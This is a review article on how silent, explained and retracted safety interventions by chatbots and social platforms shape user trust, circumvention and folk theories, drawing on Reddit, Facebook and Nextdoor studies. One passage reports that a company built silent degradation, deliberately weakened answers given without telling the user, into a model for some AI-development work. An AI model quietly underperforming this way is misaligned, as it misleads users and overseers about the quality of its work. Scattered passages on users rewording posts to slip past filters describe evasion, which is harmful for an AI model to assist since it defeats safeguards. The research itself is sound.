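# How visible safety interventions change user trust, circumvention and perceptions of AI

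## Silent, explained and retracted interventions, and how reactions to them are measured

Online platforms and AI chatbots use safety interventions, which remove, block, weaken or redirect content to prevent harm. A social network may remove a post, hide it from other users or suspend the account behind it. A chatbot may decline a request, answer it only in general terms, or pass it to a weaker system. Companies choose how much of an intervention to show the person it affects. Psychologists, legal scholars and computer scientists have studied how that choice changes people's trust in the system, their attempts to get around it, and their beliefs about what it is.

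A chatbot can withhold the same information in several ways. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, discusses a user who asks for the battery, wiring and current needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 meters away. The user could be planning a fireworks display or an attack. If the company behind the chatbot doesn't want to give out those figures, the chatbot could leave them out and write a fluent page on electrical safety and the general design of firing circuits, with no hint that anything is missing. It could refuse without explanation, as OpenAI's o3 model did when it answered a blunter version of the request with only "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." It could say that it won't give detailed ignition instructions because they could enable harm, then point to fire-safety standards and offer to draft a checklist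 for suppliers, which is roughly how GPT-5 answered. Or it could start to give the figures, only for the text to disappear halfway through and be replaced by a short message.

The page without figures is a silent intervention, meaning one that nobody tells the affected user about. More exactly, it is partial compliance, a deliberately general or incomplete answer given without saying that anything is missing. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested partial compliance as one of five kinds of reply in an experiment. Silent degradation is a broader term for deliberately weakening an AI system's answer without telling the user, and it includes answers that look complete but are worse than the model could give. Silicon Canals reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, had built silent degradation into its Fable 5 model for some work on developing language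 models. A refusal is an open statement that the system will not answer or do what the user asked. It counts as an explained intervention only if it comes with a reason, so o3's one-line apology is visible but unexplained. The vanished answer is a visible retraction, which removes content the user has already seen and leaves a trace or a replacement message.

### What "visible" can mean

A company can reveal that something happened, why it happened, or who or what did it, without revealing the others. A user who sees o3's apology learns only that the request failed.

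*The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari, 2023) makes a related distinction between a transparent process and a transparent outcome. Its example is shadowbanning on Reddit, where the platform hides a user's posts from everyone else without telling the user. A platform could make the process transparent by publishing the exact conditions for a shadowban, but still hide the outcome by never telling individual users that they had been shadowbanned.

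Explanations for an intervention can range from naming a broad topic, to citing a rule, to pointing to the offending words. Pointing to the words is harder than it sounds because the user may not have typed them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company's automated checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. If an attachment triggered a block, a notice that named only a topic would leave the user looking for the cause in their own messages.

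It can be hard to tell who or what carried out an intervention. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, sort the accounts that deliver removal messages on Reddit into bots, shared moderator-team accounts and personal accounts. They classify accounts by username, so one with "bot" or "auto" in its name counts as a bot, and they acknowledge that this misclassifies some accounts. Chatbots don't provide even a username, and the wording of an apology doesn't show whether "I" refers to the model's own training or a separate filter.

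### Where an intervention acts

The earliest place to intervene is the model's training. Older OpenAI models, as Yuan and colleagues describe them, learned to judge the user's apparent intent and then either answer in full or refuse. The newer method, safe-completion training, judges the answer. It works mainly during reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

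*r* = *h* × *s*

In an invented example, giving the full ignition figures might be very helpful (*h* = 0.9) but clearly violate policy (*s* = 0), so it earns 0. A bare apology is perfectly safe (*s* = 1) but nearly useless (*h* = 0.1), so it earns 0.1. A general answer without figures might earn 0.6, and so might a refusal with a reason and a useful alternative. The helpfulness score credits transparent refusals, but the formula has no separate term for admitting that an answer leaves something out, so training can produce silent interventions as well as open ones. Training also leaves the company no obvious event to log or attach a notice to, because a trained habit shapes an answer without triggering an alert.

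A safety classifier is a separate program that scores requests or answers for risk and triggers an intervention above a threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the company's classifiers as smaller AI systems that look for both restricted biology tasks in requests and harmful output. A classifier that checks the request can act before any text appears, while one that checks the answer as the model writes it may intervene midway, which can make a half-finished answer stop or disappear. Classifiers also produce false positives, meaning that they flag harmless requests or posts. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* gives the example of the question "What is protein?", which triggered a switch to a weaker model.

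According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), after a classifier fires, the company can stop the model from responding or add instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply. The system prompt is the standing text that a model reads before the user's messages. Without an added notice, the user would see only the steered reply.

Another option is a fallback, which sends the flagged request to a different, usually less capable model. On Fable 5 and its successor 5.1, Anthropic shows a notice that the model has switched and labels the reply with the name of the model that produced it. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to the weaker model.

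Finally, a company can act on the account, by issuing a warning or terminating it. Social platforms have long acted on both accounts and single posts. *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual escalation, from removing a post to temporary suspension to a permanent ban.

### Trust, circumvention and perception

Stated trust is what people report when researchers ask whether they trust a system. Satisfaction is their judgment of a particular exchange, and continued use is behavior. These measures can easily diverge. An engineer may distrust a chatbot but use it every day because an employer pays for it. A hobbyist who trusts it completely may quit after being blocked too often. Zheng and colleagues had participants rate each reply on ten seven-point scales, including satisfaction, frustration, ethical appropriateness and likelihood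 of future use. None of the scales explicitly measures trust, and likelihood of future use is only a prediction, which may not match what people later do.

Circumvention is any attempt to obtain or publish blocked content despite the restriction, but much of what looks like circumvention in a log is harmless. A fireworks technician who adds "I hold a license and need this for a permitted show" may be giving true and relevant context, while someone else may type the same sentence as a lie. Anthropic advises users to edit a blocked message and retry, so a researcher who counted every reworded retry as circumvention would include people who followed that advice. A user who closes the window and gives up has not circumvented anything, but the company's logs will look the same if the user takes the question to a rival chatbot.

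Zhou and colleagues show how researchers turn such distinctions into numbers. They look for three reactions to a removal: self-censorship, resistance and compliance. Self-censorship starts from the change in posting,

*x* = log(posts after ÷ (posts before + 1)),

where the added 1 stands for the removed post. An S-shaped curve then turns *x* into a probability. The midpoint sits at *x* = −1.846, the 5th percentile of ordinary monthly changes among users, so someone whose posting falls to about 16 percent of its earlier level gets a probability of one half. Resistance depends on the share of a user's later activity that moderators also remove, again with a curve, this time centered on one half. Compliance is whatever remains:

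P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) × (1 − P(resistance))

That last definition can count circumvention as compliance. A user who avoids further removals by posting the same material in coded language gets a high compliance score. The resistance score also doesn't distinguish defiance from ignorance of the rules.

Perception covers whether users think the system is fair and competent, what motives they see behind it, and whether they think it has a self. In the fireworks example, a technician who receives the page without figures may wrongly conclude that the chatbot doesn't know much about firing circuits. A bare refusal might come across as an accusation, or as a company protecting itself from lawsuits. People combine such guesses into folk theories, which are explanations of how a system works based on their own experience. Someone who watched the figures vanish could decide that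 the chatbot wanted to share them and that somebody stopped it. That would be anthropomorphism, the attribution of human feelings, intentions or a self to something that is not human.

### Resistance, consent and fear of sanctions

Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance describes people's urge to recover a freedom they feel is being taken away. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) reviews the theory's central prediction that an option becomes more attractive once somebody threatens or removes it. A limit should therefore provoke resistance only if people notice it. Schumpe and Leander draw on Brehm's later work to argue that reactance is weakest when overcoming the restriction is either very easy or impossible. If that is right, a chatbot filter that rewording sometimes defeats should provoke more reactance than one that is trivial or impossible to get past. They also argue that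 people resist less when someone offers them another way to reach the same goal. GPT-5's offer of a supplier checklist fits this argument, provided the user really wanted a safe display.

Reactance is hard to measure. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a randomized trial with 4,013 participants, used a common method. It asked participants whether a message "tried to make a decision for me" or "tried to pressure me," then averaged ratings of anger and negative thoughts. Schumpe and Leander point out that scales of this kind have led some researchers to doubt whether reactance is a motivation. A questionnaire can show that a refusal annoyed someone without showing whether the person then tried to get around it.

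Procedural justice theory leads to a more hopeful prediction, that explained interventions should win more compliance than unexplained ones. The social psychologist Tom Tyler argued in 1990 that people obey rules more readily when they think the authorities make decisions fairly, even when a decision goes against them. Katsaros and colleagues list four criteria: voice (a chance to give one's side), neutrality, respect, and trust in the authority's intentions. An explanation helps show neutrality, but it doesn't give users a voice, so a well-explained refusal with no appeal meets the criteria only in part. Explanations might instead work by persuading users that the rule is a good one, without changing their view of the procedure. *The People versus Behavioral Science* calls agreement with a rule's content substantive legitimacy and separates it from procedural legitimacy.

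Katsaros and colleagues acknowledge that the theory may not carry over to private companies, which lack the inherent legitimacy of a state. They also note that fair treatment matters to people partly because it signals that they belong to a group, and that people care more about outcomes when dealing with outsiders. It is unclear whether Twitter users feel like members of a community, and it seems more doubtful that someone alone with a chatbot does.

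Deterrence theory, which Nagin traces in *Deterrence* to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, rests on three properties of punishment: certainty, severity and immediacy. Nagin reads the criminological evidence as showing that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the punishment. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, stresses that people act on the risk they perceive, which is often far from the actual risk, and cites an estimate that a perceived risk below about 30 percent has little or no effect. Sanctions should therefore work only when people notice them or at least believe they exist. But Nagin also insists that detection has to lead to something unpleasant, and a refused chatbot request usually takes up only a few seconds of the user's time, so deterrence theory fits account warnings and suspensions better than refusals.

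Nobody devised these theories with chatbots in mind, so applying them to the fireworks request takes some extrapolation:

| What the user sees | Reactance | Procedural justice | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened answer, no notice | No resistance until the user finds out | Nothing gained, and legitimacy lost on discovery | None, unless rumors raise the perceived risk |
| Bare refusal | Resistance, especially if rewording might work | Little willingness to comply | Weak, since a retry is cheap |
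| Refusal with a reason | Less resistance if it offers another route | Most willingness to comply | Somewhat stronger if detection looks reliable |
| Answer deleted midway | Strong resistance, as the user has already had the content | Depends on the explanation that follows | Immediate and noticed, but a retry is still cheap |

Suchow and colleagues note that platform operators sometimes use shadowbans when they expect people to evade an open ban, for instance by opening a new account. On this view, a notice helps offenders by telling them when to start looking for a way around the ban. This is the main argument for silent interventions, and it conflicts with the procedural justice prediction.

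### What each kind of evidence can show

Field data record what people actually do, often on a large scale. Zhou and colleagues' dataset contains 11.8 million moderation events. But moderators decide whom to moderate and what to write, so users who received different messages may have differed beforehand. The dataset also omits silent removals because it is built from public removal messages.

Laboratory ratings avoid selection bias because the researcher decides who sees which reply, but they are less realistic. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants read an assigned motive, such as collecting timeless jokes for a coffee-table book, and then rated a reply that the researchers had generated in advance. Participants had no real need for the reply, and they went straight to the questionnaire after reading it, so the experiment could not measure attempts at circumvention.

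Researchers can survey people about interventions they have actually experienced. Katsaros and colleagues linked survey answers from 10,487 Twitter users who had broken the rules to their violations in the six months before the survey and the 90 days after it. People who felt fairly treated may already have been more willing to follow the rules, however, and controlling for past violations only partly addresses this problem. Silent interventions are even harder to study through surveys because people can't report a removal they never noticed. Suchow and colleagues instead measure suspicion by counting posts in a Reddit forum where users can check whether they are shadowbanned. They caution that this count includes people who post for other reasons and misses many who suspect a ban but never find the forum.

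Case reports (accounts by journalists, users or the companies) are often the only evidence about a recent product change. They can establish that a mechanism exists and what it looked like on screen, but not how often it occurs. The protein question shows that the filter misfired at least once, and Understanding AI reports that the same question later got a normal answer.

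## Field studies: what users do after a platform removes or hides their posts

In surveys, people whose posts were removed often say the removal feels fairer when they get a reason. Field studies can show whether they also behave differently afterward. Many of these studies use Reddit, because moderators there often post their reasons as public comments and researchers can see what the user posted before and after the removal. Facebook and Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, have also let researchers analyze internal data.

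### Does giving a reason help?

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, compared explained and unexplained removals in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. They sorted the explanations by topic and found that many taught users about the community's norms. They then used regression models to estimate how explanations related to whether users posted again and whether moderators removed those later posts, holding other recorded differences constant.

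Jhaver and colleagues found that explaining removals reduced the odds of future removals. The effect seems modest. In the MetaFilter thread *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), a Reddit moderator who had skimmed the paper took it to mean that explaining every removal would cut future removals by 20 percent, and complained that this wouldn't reduce the workload. The 20 percent figure is a reader's paraphrase, so it is only a rough guide. If it refers to odds, a 30 percent chance of another removal would fall to about 26 percent.

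The effect on later posting is less clear. In their abstract, Jhaver and colleagues say only that explanations play a role in future activity, which could mean more posting or less. Zhou and colleagues cite the study as evidence that explanations can encourage people to stay engaged. But someone who learns that a community doesn't want their kind of post might stop posting there, which would also reduce later removals.

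The rate of repeat removals can fall because people leave, even if nobody's behavior improves. Suppose 100 users each lose a post, and 40 of them have a 50 percent chance of losing another, while the other 60 have a 10 percent chance. If everyone stays, 26 percent will lose another post. If the explanation for the removal annoys 20 of the higher-risk users so much that they quit, the rate among the remaining 80 falls to 20 percent. In a study limited to people who kept posting, it would look as if the explanation had taught them the rules.

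Another problem is that moderators choose which users get an explanation. One commenter in the MetaFilter thread asked whether explanations really change behavior, or whether moderators just get good at spotting the cases that will go well. Two moderators there said they were selective. One had cut back on explanations to save time and sanity, and mentioned abusive replies. The other had stopped giving reasons after the first few attempts because some people would argue endlessly. If moderators explain removals to polite newcomers and silently delete what trolls write, the newcomers will behave better later even if nobody reads the explanations. A regression can adjust for a user's past removals, but probably not for everything a moderator picks up from the tone of a post.

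The results for bots are some evidence against this objection. A bot sends its message to everyone who triggers a rule, so it can't select agreeable users. If human moderators' explanations worked mainly because moderators chose who received them, they should have outperformed bots' explanations, but Jhaver and colleagues found no significant advantage. This comparison isn't decisive, because bots and humans tend to handle different violations.

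*Balancing Acts*, a paper on post removal on Reddit, sets out two competing predictions: a psychological backlash, in which people post more but worse content, and a learning effect, in which they absorb the rules and adjust. Research by Liangfei Qiu and a coauthor supports the learning effect. According to the UF Warrington College of Business, they analyzed about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits (Reddit's topic communities) and more than 99,000 posts. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and got more upvotes, and both changes were larger when they had received an explanation. This is again a correlation, so the worry about selective moderators also applies.

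### Who sends the message, and how long it is

Most of this research treats an explanation as either present or absent. Zhou and colleagues examine who delivered the explanation and how it was written. They compare users' scores for self-censorship, resistance and compliance.

Take an invented user who posted nine times in the month before a removal and four times in the month after. Counting the removed post as one more earlier post, the log ratio is

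*x* = log(4 ÷ (9 + 1)) ≈ −0.92

and the probability of self-censorship is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.443 × (−0.92 + 1.846))) ≈ 0.21.

A user who cuts their posting by more than half gets a self-censorship score of only 21 percent. A user whose posting doesn't change still scores about 6 percent, which affects how to interpret the group averages below.

Resistance depends on the re-moderation rate:

*r* = further removals ÷ (later posts + further removals)

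If moderators act against our user once more, *r* = 1 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.2. The resistance curve is very steep, so this gives a probability of only 0.002, and the compliance score is 0.79 × 0.998, or about 0.79. With four further removals instead of one, *r* = 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5, resistance jumps to 0.5 and compliance falls to about 0.40. (The paper prints a steepness of 0.2 in the equation but 20 in the text. Only 20 reproduces the median resistance score of 0.000045 that Zhou and colleagues report.)

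The scores work poorly in extreme cases. If the later posts in the denominator include the removed ones, a user who loses every post has an *r* of only 0.5, so even a completely defiant user gets a resistance probability of one half. A user who never posts again has a log ratio of log(0), which is undefined. The analysis then either counts the people who react most strongly as certain self-censors or drops them from the data.

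Users self-censored least and complied most after messages from bots. Average self-censorship was 0.085 higher after messages from shared moderator-team accounts and 0.072 higher after messages from moderators' personal accounts. Compliance was 0.078 lower for team accounts and 0.045 lower for personal accounts. Differences in resistance were too small to be meaningful.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's message less personally and see it as routine enforcement of a rule. They think people withdraw after a message from a team account because it is unclear whether a human or a bot sent it, which makes an appeal seem impossible. They did not measure what users thought, so laboratory experiments on automated moderators are a better test of this idea.

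The difference may also arise because bots and human moderators handle different cases. About 55 percent of the bots' messages concerned account issues, such as a new account or too little karma (Reddit's reputation score), compared with 18 percent of the messages from team accounts. New users have few earlier posts, so their posting has little room to fall and may well grow. Zhou and colleagues partly address this by comparing moderators within each type of violation, and the bots' advantage remains. But it is modest for formatting errors and much larger for harmful or illegal content, where bots may be catching the obvious violations while humans deal with the difficult ones.

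Severity mattered a lot in general. Compliance averaged 0.878 after formatting violations and 0.765 after harmful or illegal content, a category that includes copyright infringement as well as malicious posts. Longer explanations also went with more resistance, especially after serious violations. Zhou and colleagues estimated a slope for message length, where a higher number means that resistance rises more steeply as messages get longer:

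| Type of violation | Slope of resistance on message length |
|---|---|
| Account issues | 0.19 |
| Poor-quality content | 0.80 |
| Harmful or illegal content | 0.90 |

Messages that cited large community numbers showed a similar pattern, with a slope of 0.34 for account issues and 1.14 for harmful content. Zhou and colleagues call this an "irony of effort" and suggest that a long justification signals how serious the intervention is, which provokes reactance. Alternatively, moderators may write more to people who have behaved worse or have already argued with them, in which case the conflict would lead to the long message.

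Messages with more causal explanation were associated with less resistance overall, so the previous finding does not show that giving reasons backfires. Messages with more logical connectives were associated with less resistance after formatting errors but more after account issues. This may be because users can add a missing tag but can only wait if their account is two days old. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoned explanations help only when the violation is clear and correctable. These contrasts are tentative, because of the 480 they tested to see whether wording works differently across contexts, only 33 remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

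### Hiding compared with deletion

An unexplained removal on Reddit is a silent intervention only if the author doesn't notice it. Facebook offers a cleaner comparison. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studies a safety classifier that scores each comment from 0 to 1 for violence and incitement. Facebook hides comments that score above one threshold, and readers see them only if they choose to show all comments. It deletes comments that score above a higher threshold and warns the people who wrote them. Repeat offenders are also blocked from posting for a day.

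The two thresholds allow something close to an experiment. A comment that scores just below a threshold is nearly identical to one that scores just above it, but the second is much more likely to trigger the intervention. If the users who posted them then behave differently, the intervention is probably the reason. This method, called regression discontinuity, avoids the problem of moderators choosing whom to answer.

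The line isn't perfectly sharp, because users can report a low-scoring comment and other systems can spare a high-scoring one. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide the jump in later behavior by the jump in the probability of the intervention:

effect = change in later behavior at the threshold ÷ change in the probability of deletion at the threshold

Suppose authors just below the deletion threshold average 0.23 later violations and those just above it average 0.17, while the probability of deletion rises from 20 to 70 percent. The estimated effect of deletion is then −0.06 ÷ 0.5 = −0.12 violations.

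The real data covered 412 million comments by 1.3 million adult users in the United States between June and August 2022. For users with no recent violations, the estimated effects were as follows, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses:

| Intervention and follow-up | Later posts and comments | Later comments hidden or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, 7 days | −4.55 (−6.00 to −3.11) | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) |
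| Deletion, 28 days | −1.99 (−10.12 to 6.14) | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) |
| Hiding, 7 days | −0.57 (−1.41 to 0.27) | 0.007 (−0.011 to 0.026) |
| Hiding, 28 days | −0.35 (−6.11 to 5.41) | 0.032 (−0.007 to 0.071) |

Users just below the deletion threshold wrote about 13 comments each in the following week, and Facebook hid or deleted an average of 0.23 comments per user. Deletion cut activity by about a third and later violations by about half relative to those figures. Violations fell more than activity did, so the drop in violations doesn't seem to be only a result of people commenting less.

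Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that users gradually returned to their normal level of activity but continued to break fewer rules. The lasting drop in rule-breaking is well supported, but the return to normal activity is less certain. The 28-day interval for activity runs from a loss of about ten comments to a gain of six, which is compatible with a full recovery but also with a loss larger than in the first week.

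Hiding had no significant effect on either outcome. The confidence interval for the seven-day result excludes a reduction in violations even a tenth as large as the one from deletion.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes the notice as the most straightforward explanation for the difference, because users are told when their content is deleted but don't know when Facebook has hidden it. Given the study's design, this explanation seems plausible but unproven.

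Deletion also differs from hiding in that the comment disappears for everybody, the author gets a warning, and the deleted comments are worse to begin with. Deterrence theory would predict the same result from the threat of a suspension, whether or not the author learned anything about the rules. To isolate the effect of the notice, Facebook would have had to delete some comments silently, or hide some and tell their authors, and it did neither.

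The study measures the effect of deleting a comment that Facebook would otherwise have hidden, because any comment near the deletion threshold had already passed the hiding threshold. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that deletion could have a larger effect when compared with doing nothing.

### Effects on everyone else

Platforms also hope that hiding offensive content will improve how other people behave. Grüning and Katsaros tested this in two randomized trials on Nextdoor, where members join with their real names and home addresses. Each trial had 100,000 members, half with a filter and half without.

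In the first trial, in 2022, Nextdoor hid a comment from the filter group once a member had reported it and a model predicted that community moderators would vote to remove it. Reports often came late, so the filter reduced views of offensive comments by only 12 percent. The second trial, which began in November 2023, didn't require reports. Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity, rated posts and comments almost as soon as they appeared, and Nextdoor hid anything that scored 0.70 or more from the filter group's newsfeed. Views of offensive posts fell by 95 percent.

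Little else changed in either trial. Members with the filter visited, read and posted about as much as members without it, and wrote about as much offensive content. The one exception was that the comments members read in the second trial were slightly less toxic on average.

The Nextdoor trials test what happens when people see less offensive content, and provide little evidence about authors whose posts a platform hides. Nextdoor assigned the filter to viewers, so whether a rude post was hidden depended on who was looking at it. Members of the filter group had no more of their own posts hidden, on average, than anyone else. Grüning and Katsaros nevertheless present these results as an extension of the Facebook finding on hiding.

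The 95 percent figure also reflects a small absolute change, because offensive posts made up only about one in 1,700 post views in the control group. Based on the averages that Grüning and Katsaros report, the second filter spared each member about 0.25 offensive posts and comments over the follow-up period, while the much weaker first filter spared each member about 0.3 offensive comments. This comparison is rough because the two trials defined "offensive" differently and ran for different lengths of time, but it weakens the argument that the second trial was a far stronger test.

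Offensive writing was rare too, averaging 0.002 comments per member in the second trial. A rough calculation from the reported sensitivity suggests that the trial could have missed a drop of up to about half. Grüning and Katsaros also ran Bayesian analyses that favored no effect, but on samples of only 1,000 members. In the second trial, the same method favored no effect on views of offensive comments, even though the filter had clearly reduced those views. The evidence on visits is stronger because a large decline would have been hard to miss, which offers some reassurance to platforms worried that filtering will drive people away.

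On Facebook, by contrast, deleting a comment affected what other people wrote. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that a deletion led other participants to write about seven fewer comments, and about 0.9 fewer that Facebook later hid or deleted. Those participants saw no sign of the deletion, so perhaps they wrote less because the comment that would have angered them was gone. Longer threads showed no clear effect, possibly because fewer people would have seen any given comment.

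Reddit's public explanations let onlookers see both the removal and the reason for it. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) studied these onlookers in two large communities, r/AskReddit and r/science. They identified 636 removal explanations from June 2022 and treated everyone else who had commented in the same threads as a witness. They then compared these witnesses over the following six months with similar users who hadn't commented in any thread with an explanation. They describe the dataset as 85.5 million posts, but the totals they list for the two communities add up to about 5.8 million submissions and comments.

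Witnesses went on to post and interact more than the matched users, but the quality of their posts didn't significantly improve. Jhaver and colleagues relate the result to deterrence theory, in which punishing one person discourages others, but these findings seem to fit the theory poorly.

The extra activity may also come partly from how the study chose its groups. Witnesses had, by definition, just commented in the community. The study assigned an arbitrary comparison date to the matched users, some of whom may have lost interest weeks earlier. Matching on past activity reduces this problem but may not remove it. Commenting in a thread also doesn't prove that someone read the explanation, since they could have commented before it appeared and never returned.

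### Warnings before posting, and signs of evasion

Fewer removals can also mean that users have become better at evading detection. This problem affects the Facebook study as well as Zhou and colleagues' compliance score. A Facebook user who learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed would appear to have reformed.

A trial of Post Guidance, a Reddit feature that checks a draft while the user is still writing it, gives some idea of how much this matters. Moderators set the rules. On r/AskReddit, for example, every title must end with a question mark, and a user who forgets it sees a message and can't submit the post until they fix it. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, enrolled 97,616 people who started to write a post in one of 33 communities in the summer of 2023. A random half, 48,823 people, had the feature. The researchers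 followed each person for 28 days:

| | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |

Because the researchers assigned Post Guidance at random, moderators' choices about where to use it can't explain the difference. The number of posts that stayed up rose by 5.8 percent (confidence interval 0.6 to 11.2 percent). But the group with the feature had about 8,200 fewer removed posts and only about 1,260 more that stayed up, so most of the drop in removals came from posts that people never submitted. Some of those were probably spam, while others may have come from people who would have been welcome if they had tried again.

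The people who saw these warnings didn't leave the communities in large numbers. The number of days they were active fell by 1.4 percent, just short of statistical significance. Posts in the Post Guidance group drew 28.6 percent more comments and 36.1 percent more upvotes. Those gains might shrink if everyone had the feature, since the better posts were competing for attention with posts from the group without it.

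Removals by AutoModerator, Reddit's programmable filter, fell by 34.9 percent, but removals by human moderators didn't fall. Among people who submitted at least one post, human removals rose by 17.7 percent. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some users saw which rule they had broken and changed their posts just enough to get past the filters, leaving human moderators to catch them.

That is plausible, but the 17.7 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The total number of human removals barely changed, while the feature discouraged some people from posting, so the average number of removals per poster would rise even if nobody evaded anything. The average could also rise because users add a missing question mark in good faith, get past AutoModerator, and then lose the post for breaking another rule that only a human would notice.

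Reports from other members offer a partial check, because people can still report a post that fools a keyword filter. Reports fell by 9.4 percent overall, which suggests that many of the posts really were better. But reports increased in communities with more than seven Post Guidance rules, which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues attribute to borderline posts that moderators accept and other members object to. Someone would have to read those posts to find out how many of their authors deliberately worked around a rule.

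## Surveys and interviews: what users believe when moderation is hidden

Posting records show what people did after a removal, but not whether they noticed it or what they thought had happened. On Reddit, many people don't notice. The site doesn't automatically tell authors when moderators remove a post, and the post still appears on the author's profile page. The author may have to look for the post in the community to discover that it was removed.

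### Asking people within hours of a removal

Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed people whose posts had been removed, including those who hadn't noticed the removal. Their script picked random communities, took the newest post from each, waited three hours and checked whether the post was still up. If it was gone, the script sent the poster a link to the removed post and a survey invitation. After a week they had 907 usable responses. Of these respondents, 379 (41.8 percent) first learned of the removal from the invitation.

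About 60 percent of respondents disagreed that the removal of their post was fair, and 24 percent agreed. Jhaver and colleagues sorted 849 written answers by theme, and one answer could fit several themes. Of these answers, 37 percent showed that the person didn't understand why the post was removed, 29 percent expressed frustration, and 18 percent accepted the removal as appropriate.

People who accepted a removal didn't always regret the post. Some admitted they hadn't read the rules. Others called themselves trolls and had expected the removal, including one who had hoped for "confused and funny reactions" before moderators stepped in.

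Some people objected more to not being told about the removal than to the removal itself. One said the removal "doesn't bother me" but "it's not ok that I didn't get informed." Another felt "left out of the loop" and probably wouldn't post there again until they found out what the problem was. A third, who had received no notice, was sure the moderators had punished them for disagreeing with them.

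Jhaver and colleagues used regression models to estimate which factors were associated with a better opinion of the removal. The table gives standardized coefficients, which show how many standard deviations a rating changes when a factor rises by one standard deviation. The coefficients come from several models, so small differences between rows don't mean much.

| Factor | Removal seemed fair | Likely to post again |
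|---|---|---|
| Received an explanation | 0.384 | 0.088 |
| Explanation contained new information | 0.200 | not significant |
| Noticed the removal before the survey | 0.265 | not significant |
| Expected the removal | 0.334 | 0.083 |
| Spent longer writing the post | −0.118 | −0.136 |
| Found the rules clear | 0.170 | 0.223 |
| Read the rules before posting | −0.314 | not significant |

In a rough conversion of the first row, based on the published percentages, people who received an explanation rated the removal about one point fairer on a five-point scale, but their stated willingness to post again was only about a quarter of a point higher. Explanations therefore seem to improve perceived fairness much more than loyalty to the community. The willingness rating is also only a prediction of what people would do.

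These are correlations, and moderators' choices about whom to give an explanation may again partly explain them. The study also relied on people's own reports of whether they got an explanation, so anyone who overlooked a moderator's message would count as not having received one.

In Jhaver and colleagues' regression, people who merely noticed that the community had rules rated removals as slightly fairer, but people who read the rules rated them as less fair. The paper's abstract says the opposite about reading the rules. The written answers suggest a reason for the lower ratings. Some people had checked the rules, believed they had followed them, and lost the post anyway. Others thought a rule was too subjective to follow, such as one requiring posts to fit a community's "aesthetic." A notice that only cites the rule probably won't persuade either group.

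Of the people contacted, 8.2 percent submitted the survey, which implies the researchers messaged roughly 12,900 people. Respondents were mostly male and under 25. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages may overstate how unhappy moderated users are in general.

### The theories people form

Self-selection is a bigger problem in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?* (Suzor, West and colleagues, 2019). It draws on 380 reports of removed posts and suspended profiles that people submitted to the advocacy site Onlinecensorship.org between 2015 and 2017. Most concerned Facebook, Instagram or Twitter. Suzor and colleagues acknowledge that these people probably felt more aggrieved than the average moderated user. The reports therefore can't show how common a belief is, but they show how people reason when they have little information.

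In 108 of the accounts, people weren't sure what content had triggered the action. One was the Australian owner of a Facebook page with many contributors. Facebook had taken down the whole page and said only that one of its posts contained "malicious or misleading content." The owner guessed that it was either a post about authoritarianism in American politics or one about China's plans for a global power grid, and concluded that the motive was political. The owner offered to delete the post, but Facebook refused and didn't say which one it was.

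Of the 380 people, 190 were confident that they understood the platform's decision, and 214 gave explanations that Suzor and colleagues judged to be the users' own rationalizations. At least 24 people must therefore have been confident in a theory of their own. The researchers couldn't see the platforms' records either, so some of these theories may have been right.

Ninety-six people from across the political spectrum suspected a political motive. A conservative thought Facebook's young staff couldn't tell personal offense from actual offense. A feminist suspected male moderators hostile to women and minorities. Fifty people believed an algorithm had made or assisted the decision, and they often thought opponents had exploited it. A Syrian activist, for example, blamed supporters of Assad and Putin for reporting posts in bulk until an automatic system deleted them.

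A sanction can also strengthen the belief it was meant to discourage. Twitter suspended one user after a discussion of "Pizzagate," a hoax about a child-trafficking ring in a pizza restaurant. The user took the suspension as proof of a cover-up and wrote of wearing such suspensions "like badges of honor." The suspension was visible to the user, so telling people they have been punished doesn't by itself prevent conspiracy theories. Suzor and colleagues blame poor explanations for much of this theorizing, but a better explanation seems unlikely to have satisfied this user.

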